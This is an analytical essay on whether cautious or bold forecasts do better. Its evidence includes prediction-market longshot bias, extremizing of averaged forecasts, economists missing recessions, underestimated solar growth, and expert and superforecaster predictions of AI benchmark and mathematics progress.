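Only about 16 of the 109 entries in their evidence table concern making the predicted change smaller, by shrinking a trend, a seasonal pattern or an estimated effect. The largest groups of papers concern averaging forecasts from different people or methods, and splitting a problem into parts. Eight of the 16 compare ordinary trend forecasts with "damped" ones, in which the trend gradually flattens out, for data that vary a lot. Damping reduced error by an average of 12%, which is useful but much less than the headline figure.

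Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, accept the rule for the average situation but give examples where it fails. They tested standard methods on 998 monthly data series. A damped trend, applied after removing seasonal patterns, did best overall, but ARIMA models, which they consider less conservative, came second in almost every category. On series where the ranking of methods had been stable, ARIMA did about 35% better than simpler methods. On series with clear trends or seasonal patterns, only the damped trend and ARIMA beat repeating the last seasonally adjusted value.

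Their other example concerns the price of petrol. Giving four explanatory variables equal weight, as a strict reading of the rule suggests, was generally worse than estimating the weights from the data. Equal weights did about as well only when there were just 24 months of data.

In *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated*, Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015) reply that the winning damped method follows most of their guidelines, so the test supports their rule. They agree to count the petrol example against the rule, which makes the score 102 to 4. The same experiment can support either side because the rule lacks a precise definition of which methods are conservative. Without one, a method that correctly predicted a large change could always be counted as having followed the available knowledge.

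Goodwin (2015), in *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?*, warns that the word "conservative" may mislead people, and asks for research on whether the guidelines apply to probabilities and ranges. Green and colleagues agree that this research is still needed. Soyer and Hogarth (2015), in *The golden rule of forecasting*, raise the problem of highly improbable events. Green and colleagues reply that forecasters should estimate the likelihood and effects of such events, and leave decisions about precautions to others.

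The Golden Rule therefore supports using evidence carefully, which sometimes leads to a modest forecast. The papers compare methods, most of which give a single number, so they don't show whether people who sound certain are overconfident.

### The price of unlikely outcomes

Betting markets allow a more direct test of whether people overestimate the chance of unlikely events. On Kalshi and Polymarket, a contract that costs 5 cents and pays $1 if an event happens implies a chance of about 5%. Racetrack gamblers have long lost more on outsiders than on favourites, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. If these markets have the same bias, bold predictions come true less often than their prices imply.

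In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, recorded on the last day of trading and up to ten days earlier. Buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average, while buyers of those priced above 50 cents made a small profit.

That loss exaggerates the error in the probabilities. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40% on average, although its price is only two percentage points too high. Someone who bets against the event pays 95 cents and wins 97% of the time, for an average profit of about 2%.

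Bürgi and colleagues thought the bias might be weakening because it was smaller in early 2025 than in 2024. But it had been nearly as small in 2022, so this may not be a trend.

A larger study of Polymarket shows how much the result depends on what the tester counts. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. It calculated what buyers would have earned by holding each contract until the outcome was known, and averaged the returns in three ways.

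| What gets equal weight | Return below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +0.39% |

An event such as a presidential election can have many contracts, one for each candidate. Suppose longshots return 10% in nine events with one contract each, and lose 20% in one event with thirty contracts. Longshots then lose 13% on average if every contract counts equally, but gain 7% if every event does. On Polymarket, too, events with many contracts tended to have worse returns on longshots. Counting a hundred failed predictions about one pandemic as a hundred separate failures creates the same problem.

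The estimated return per dollar spent is also very uncertain, with a 95% range from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. The bias was clearest in politics and cryptocurrency, where longshots lost money both per contract and per dollar. In sports, the estimated returns on longshots were positive on both measures. In weather markets, longshots lost 25% per contract but gained 25% per dollar.

Across the whole market, with each contract weighted equally, losses were largest at prices of around 20 to 25 cents, not among the cheapest contracts. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that people overrate only the most extreme possibilities.

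*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* shows that overpriced longshots can be part of a wider pattern in which prices are too close to 50%. Political prices on Kalshi follow this pattern, so a contract trading at 70 cents a week before the outcome has about an 83% chance of winning. The same correction turns a 10-cent price into a chance of just under 2%, much as it did for distant sports events. Someone who buys the 10-cent contract overestimates the chance of an unlikely event, but the market as a whole is underconfident, because the price should be closer to zero.

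Weather prices in the last two days of trading are overconfident, unlike political prices. A price of 75 cents corresponds to a chance of about 69% in weather markets, compared with 89% in politics. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) adds that pooling cheap contracts on unusual temperatures with expensive contracts on the likeliest ones can hide opposite errors in the two groups.

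The studies' results differ for political contracts on Kalshi. Bürgi and colleagues used each contract's last price of the day and found a bias too small to distinguish from zero. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* used individual trades and covered longer periods before the outcome.

These records support the second version of the observation in some markets, since unlikely outcomes happened less often than the prices implied. They can't show why people bought the contracts. A buyer may overestimate the chance, enjoy a small bet on a big prize, or want protection against a bad outcome. Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce the Kalshi pattern by assuming modest disagreement between traders and a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities, but other explanations could also fit.

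The losses do not come from a fixed group of gullible people either. On Polymarket, the 10% of accounts that most habitually bought longshots made 27% of the next month's purchases below 10 cents, but their returns were about the same as those of other longshot buyers.

### Crowds that are too timid

If caution always helped, moving an averaged forecast closer to 50% would improve it. Researchers on Tetlock's tournament found the reverse. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why averages often improve when a tester pushes them toward 0% or 100%, a practice called extremizing. The usual formula is

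adjusted probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where p is the average forecast and a sets the strength of the push. With a at 2.5, an average of 70% becomes 89%. The formula multiplies the log-odds by a, so it has the same effect as a weight w of 2.5 against a reference forecast of 50%.

One reason an average of forecasts can be too cautious is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the evidence justifies 99%, and three forecasters say 90%, 99% and 99.9%. The low and high forecasts are each off by a factor of about 10 in odds. But the low one is 9 percentage points away and the high one less than 1, so the average is only 96.3%. The median, 99%, avoids this problem.

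Baron and colleagues were puzzled to find that extremizing improved the median too. They attribute this to forecasters honestly shrinking their estimates toward 50%, which makes the consensus too cautious. Suppose five people each start at 50%, and each has one independent piece of evidence that justifies 60%. Together, the five pieces justify about 88%. But if all five people got their evidence from the same newspaper article, the right answer is still 60%.

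How far to push a forecast therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, which a tester rarely knows. In the example, the right value of a is 5 in the first case and 1 in the second. If 70% was correct, pushing it to 89% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.247, almost as bad as the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Baron and colleagues have found cases where the best a was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

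*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* reports that in 2014 Satopää and colleagues also got better results from extremizing, on a set of questions about world politics. But it cautions that the value of *a* is a free choice. A tester should estimate it from earlier questions, as with a recalibration rate.

These results contradict the idea that less confidence is always better, but they don't show that dramatic predictions deserve more belief. Extremizing an average forecast of 10% for a coup, with a at 2.5, lowers it to 0.4%, a more confident forecast that no coup will happen. Where the crowd gives most dramatic events less than a 50% chance, extremizing pushes most of its forecasts for them closer to zero.

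Nor does a timid average show that the individuals were timid, so evidence about averages can't settle how far to trust one bold forecaster.

### Analysts who should have said more

Individual forecasters can also be too cautious. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and their probabilities were fairly well calibrated. Their main fault was underconfidence, which was worse for harder forecasts and for those more important to policy. Recalibrating the forecasts to make them more confident removed much of the error.

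Fear of blame could explain this pattern, but the study can't confirm that motive, since important questions may differ from unimportant ones in other ways. It also doesn't show that the analysts should have predicted more change, because forecasters can be underconfident that things will stay the same, as when they give a government an 80% chance of surviving and the right figure is 95%.

A study of stock analysts comes closer to testing bold claims. In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (2005), Michael Clement and Senyo Tse compared each analyst's new forecast of a company's earnings with the consensus at the time and with the analyst's previous forecast. They called the new forecast bold if it was above both or below both, and herding otherwise. The bold forecasts were more accurate.

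This seems to conflict with Denrell and Fang's finding that the forecaster who predicted the most extreme events had the worst overall record, but the two studies use "bold" differently. Clement and Tse count a forecast as bold even if it is only one cent above both numbers, whereas Denrell and Fang looked for forecasts more than 20% away from the average. Analysts should move away from the consensus when they learn something new about a company, but those who merely exaggerate will often move too far.

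Clement and Tse also found that analysts with better past records, more experience and larger employers were more likely to be bold. Their boldness may therefore reflect their knowledge rather than make them accurate, and an ignorant analyst would probably not forecast better by disagreeing with the consensus more often. Still, the result counts against the third version of the observation, because analysts who stayed near the consensus were not the better forecasters.

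### Why good average forecasts miss recessions

Economists' growth forecasts are a well-known case of cautious predictions failing. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), by Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani, covers forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Of the 153 recessions, the consensus of private-sector economists had predicted only five by April of the year before. Forecasters usually sensed that a recession year would be different, but they badly underestimated the fall in output until the year was almost over. Official bodies' forecasts were nearly identical, and both groups also missed strong booms.

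The forecasters could still have had good average records, because recessions are uncommon. Suppose growth is 3% in nine years out of ten and −2% in the tenth. One forecaster always predicts 2.5%, the long-run average. Another correctly predicts the recession but also predicts two that don't happen.

| | Error in an ordinary year | Error in the recession | Average squared error over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
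| Always predicts 2.5% | 0.5 points | 4.5 points | 2.25 |
| Predicts the recession, with two false alarms | 0, or 5 points in a false alarm | 0 | 5.0 |

The forecaster who never predicts a recession has less than half the other's average squared error. A finance ministry might still prefer the other forecaster if preparing for a recession that doesn't come costs much less than being unprepared for one that does. The average error doesn't reflect this difference in cost because it weights errors of the same size equally in every year.

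A forecaster who misses a recession may still have seen the danger. If growth is 3% without a recession and −2% with one, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 3 − 5p percent, where p is the chance of a recession. When warning signs raise that chance from 10% to 30%, the best forecast falls only from 2.5% to 1.5%, and it doesn't drop below zero until the chance passes 60%. At a 30% chance, predicting −2% would have an expected squared error of 17.5, compared with 5.25 for predicting 1.5%.

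A consensus forecast of 1.5% growth could come from economists who saw a serious risk of recession or from economists who expected a slightly weak year. A tester can tell which only if the economists also state the probability of a recession.

Averaging outcomes can't explain everything An and colleagues found. By the middle of a recession year, much of the bad news has arrived, so forecasts should fall quickly. They fell faster than in ordinary years, but not fast enough. Forecasters were also slow to adjust in booms, which suggests that they are reluctant to respond to either good or bad news. The average forecasts in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* suggest the same. The record can't show whether forecasters are reluctant to change their minds or afraid to move before everyone else does.

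## Where cautious forecasts failed: solar power and AI

Forecasting little change works well for quantities that stay near an average, such as economic growth, because even a recession eventually ends. Other quantities grow by a similar percentage every year, so they have no average to return to, and forecasts of little change become less accurate over longer periods.

### Small steps on a growing quantity

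Suppose a quantity was 50 last year, is 100 now and will keep doubling. A careful forecaster expects the latest increase of 50 to repeat every year and predicts 350 in five years. The actual figure will be 3,200.

The careful forecast implies that growth will fall from 100% to 50% next year, and to 17% by the fifth year. The forecaster probably doesn't notice this large slowdown, because the forecast looks like a natural continuation on an ordinary graph. On a logarithmic graph, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the doubling is a straight line and the careful forecast bends sharply away from it.

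In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency, which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. The projected increase averages 10.5 gigawatts a year. Adding the same amount each year would mean growth of 46% in the first year and less than 5% in the last, with about 97 gigawatts in place by 2016. Capacity actually grew by about 40% a year.

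The agency could object that this was a scenario, not a forecast, because it assumed governments would adopt no new policies. Several governments did expand their support for solar power, so the condition failed and a strict tester might drop the claim. But many people used such scenarios as forecasts. New policies also can't explain the whole gap, because solar power became easier to support as it got cheaper.

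Projections of solar power's cost were also too cautious. Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the kind of computer models that inform climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs fell 15% a year.

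| Annual fall in cost | Cost in 2020 of a system that cost $100 in 2010 |
|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | $77 |
| 6% (faster than every projection) | $54 |
| 10% (roughly the trend over previous decades) | $35 |
| 15% (what happened) | $20 |

Extending the old trend would also have been too cautious, but it would have come closer than any of the 2,905 projections. Those projections came from a limited number of models with similar assumptions, so they shouldn't be counted as 2,905 separate mistakes. For example, modellers often set a floor below which costs couldn't fall.

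Choosing solar power as the example favours trend extrapolation, because we already know that its trend continued. Way and colleagues partly address this by using forecasting methods that researchers had tested on past data for more than 50 technologies. For coal, oil and gas, which cost about as much as they did 140 years ago after inflation, these methods predict almost no change. The technologies tested may still not be a fair sample, because inventions that failed early rarely leave decades of cost records.

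### The same forecasters on AI and green technology

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for a tournament about threats to humanity. It fixed 172 questions in advance, and 38 now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the largest surprises were about AI.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts in the field |
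|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its actual score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts expected slower progress than happened. On average, the superforecasters gave the actual results a 9.7% probability, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

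The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million, or 32 and 60 times as much.

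On all six questions, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on green technology. Over all the settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. These results are consistent with the superforecasters' general caution helping in some fields and hurting in others, although six questions can't establish that.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than individuals, with weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule but none that it beat the trend rule.

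These results pool all the subjects, so the no-change rule may have done well on questions about nuclear weapons and badly on AI. They still show why a forecaster who is accurate overall won't necessarily forecast a fast-moving technology well, since that accuracy can come mostly from questions where little happens.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

The 2025 AI Digest survey had a very different group of 421 participants, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. At the start of 2025 they forecast how AI would score on five tests by the end of the year. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

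| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% (72% after OpenAI's o3 model) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
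| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four tests scored in percentages, these forecasts were off by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have been off by 30, even starting from o3's scores. Many people would have called the forecasts hype because they predicted that scores would rise steeply in a single year.

The forecasts were also too low more often than too high. Epoch AI suspects that some participants didn't extend the existing trend on Cybench. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts than those who expected them later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance.

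The survey's biggest miss was on revenue. Participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even from the correct figure, the growth they predicted would have brought revenue to only about $22 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, while many participants had assumed it would double or triple.

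The same people overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Better-known experts expected less progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys leading computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in mid-2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026.

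At the end of 2025, the panel's median expert forecast a score of 14% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, for 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the hard part had only 15 problems. The new model solved five, and four earlier models had already solved three between them. Scores on such a small test vary too much to measure how wrong the experts were.

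The panel's forecasts of task length are better evidence. The evaluation group METR measures AI by the longest software task that a model completes 80% of the time, with length counted as the hours a skilled human would need. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that began on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted a record of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and on 8 May METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

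These experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies that the record doubles about every seven months. They expected compounding growth but underestimated its speed, so knowing about compounding isn't enough by itself. In early 2025, forecasters also had to decide whether a recent acceleration in progress would last.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous mathematical questions, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve one or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert put the chance at 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

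Many sceptical panellists used the base rate. At a constant rate, one solution in 25 years implies about a 9% chance of another by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The first two figures almost exactly match the panel's medians, although this may be a coincidence because panellists gave many other reasons. Some thought that such problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" beyond current AI, while others pointed to AI's rapid gains on mathematics tests. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

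AI solved one of the problems about a year later. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that, under the equations describing how fluids move, a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents working together found the proof in 88 hours, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean confirmed it. In November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a formally verified proof of a second Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI.

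The base rate described how quickly people solved such problems, so it was a poor guide to what a new kind of problem-solver could do. But one surprise isn't enough to show that the panel was badly calibrated.

Under the rules that Murphy and colleagues reproduce, the question officially resolves "yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution with AI, and "no" otherwise. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) stated that the problem "has apparently been settled". Three months later, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance but repeated that the institute's evaluation would be unhurried. The prize rules require that at least two years pass after publication and that mathematicians generally accept the solution.

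OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize, and no proof published in September 2026 could qualify for it before September 2028. If the judges wait for the institute's full process, the 2027 question will resolve "no", although AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. A 10% forecast would then have a Brier score of 0.01. If the judges accept an earlier statement from the institute, the question will resolve "yes" and the same forecast will score 0.81.

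Some forecasters had accounted for this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. His 2% is therefore little guide to how good he expected AI to be, and the panel's 10% probably reflects doubts about both AI and official recognition. A tester who wants to know whether people underestimated AI should score the mathematical claim separately from the official recognition and report how each was worded.

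Other surveys don't depend on the Clay Institute's timetable. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd himself had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%.

Some people had been more confident that nothing would happen soon. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president thought AI was a long way from contributing anything serious on the Millennium problems. But in January 2025 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had suggested that his team and its partners might solve one within a year and a half.

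### Why two scorecards disagree

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders predicted developments slightly too early, and Todd suggests that readers should have expected things the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

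He underestimated AI progress too. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but AI passed 40% a year before that. In three of his five formal forecasts, the result fell within the range he gave. The other two forecasts were much too low. He blames his tendency to split the difference between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

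That last rule needs adjusting when test scores are close to the 100% maximum. On the log-odds scale from the previous sections, a rise from 80% to 90% halves the share of wrong answers, so it is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%.

AI Forecast Ledger gives the opposite impression. It collects the loudest public predictions about AI. As of 4 September 2026, it had settled five of its eleven predictions, and only one of those five had come true.

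| Prediction | Forecaster | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Hit |
| AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Geoffrey Hinton | Missed |
| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Dario Amodei | Missed |
| AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk | Missed |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Sam Altman | Missed |

The one hit is the same event to which the superforecasters had given 2.3%.

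The two scorecards can both be right, partly because they treat lateness differently. The year and a half Hassabis suggested ended in July 2026, and OpenAI solved the problem that September. In a ledger, his forecast would count as a miss, because the deadline had passed and another company did it. By Todd's approach, his forecast would be two months too early, while the researchers' median of 2054 was about 28 years too late.

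Both measures are valid. Someone deciding whether to sign a contract by July needs to know that the deadline was missed, but someone planning a career in mathematics would have been far better off relying on Hassabis's forecast than on the median researcher's.

The two scorecards also cover different kinds of claim. Most of the forecasts Todd scores are about test results, which anyone can check and companies work hard to improve. Three of the ledger's four misses are about work, where employers, customers and regulators affect the pace of change. The verdict on Hinton also depends on how a judge reads his claim.

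Both samples also have selection problems. The ledger's entry on radiologists dates from June 2026, years after the deadline, when the outcome was already known. Claims about 2025 come due before claims about 2029, so the five settled entries lean toward forecasts that expected change soonest. Of the six open entries, the ledger lists three as on track. Five claims are a very small sample. If they were independent, one success in five would be compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 72%.

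Todd wrote his comparison after the results were in and chose which forecasts to discuss. He had also argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the conclusion that others underestimated AI progress suits him. But he reports his own misses, and many of his comparisons use LEAP questions that the Forecasting Research Institute had set beforehand.

A bold scenario shows the difference between the two measures. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI automating its own research and becoming far more capable than people by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Later data raised this to about 75%. At that speed, something the scenario placed 12 months away takes 16 months, so nearly every dated milestone would count as a miss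 on a ledger.

The forecasters graded their own scenario, and their result for 2025 depends on the averaging method. Giving every prediction equal weight produces a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, instead of about 65%. The scenario was too cautious about revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

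### What the sceptics got right

Forecasts that AI would have a small economic effect have held so far. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that none have appeared. American unemployment is slightly lower than when Amodei gave his warning, although his deadline hasn't passed. Murphy and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 that found small effects on total employment, and one that found a significant fall in entry-level hiring for the occupations most exposed to AI.

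The economist Jason Furman estimated that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, mainly because companies were spending so much on computers and software. Sceptics who said that AI wouldn't affect GDP were therefore wrong, but those who said it wouldn't yet make the whole economy much more productive could still be right. A tester should score the claim about productivity.

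These successes show limited skill, because employment and productivity rarely change much in two years, even when an important technology arrives, so a simple reference forecast would have predicted them too. But they do show that inferring economic upheaval directly from test scores was a mistake. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says models have become impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but useful only at the slower rate the sceptics predicted. Epoch AI thinks its survey largely supports him, except that AI companies' revenue grew faster than even the optimists expected.

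AI revenue can grow for a while without a matching rise in productivity, because a company may pay for AI long before it reorganises its work around it. Revenue of $30 billion is also only about a tenth of 1% of the American economy. If it quintupled every year, though, it would reach $3.8 trillion in three years. The cautious claim that this revenue is too small to matter has the same weakness as the solar projections, because the revenue is compounding.

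### How much one surprise can prove

This record is weaker evidence for trusting bold forecasts about technology than it looks. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' probabilities would imply one in 500. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved, as did the later surprises in FrontierMath, task length and the Millennium problems, so together they count as little more than one large surprise.

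Solar power and AI are separate cases, but people discuss both because they beat expectations. Using them as examples of timid forecasting is a version of the forecaster's dilemma, because it picks out big changes and then checks who foresaw them. Someone who started with disappointments, such as green hydrogen, carbon capture and the self-driving cars that executives promised by 2020, would conclude that forecasters are too optimistic.

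The 2022 tournament is a fairer test because it asked about several fields before anyone knew which would surprise people. In the cases above, its forecasters were too cautious about AI and too bold about green technology, and they didn't beat a simple trend overall. These results support using the trend as the reference forecast more than they support either caution or boldness. But this is only one tournament, and most of its questions are still open.

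Forecasters still have to decide which trend to extend. The AI researchers who expected the pace before 2024 to return had a reasonable argument, since unusually fast growth often slows down. Suppose a test score's odds have doubled every year for a decade, but quadrupled last year. From a score of 10%, two more years at the slower pace would bring it to 31%, and two at the faster pace to 64%. A forecaster who can't choose between them should publish a range that includes both, because a single forecast halfway between would hide most of the uncertainty.

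The next questions should distinguish better between the groups. Leaders of AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Murphy and colleagues. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and expected this around 2050 if it happens. Todd's rule of thumb is based on the same 18 months it describes, so it hasn't been tested independently. Applied to longer horizons, it implies that something promised in 2025 for 2027 would arrive between 2027 and 2031. That is far enough from 2050 for the outcome to show which forecast was closer.
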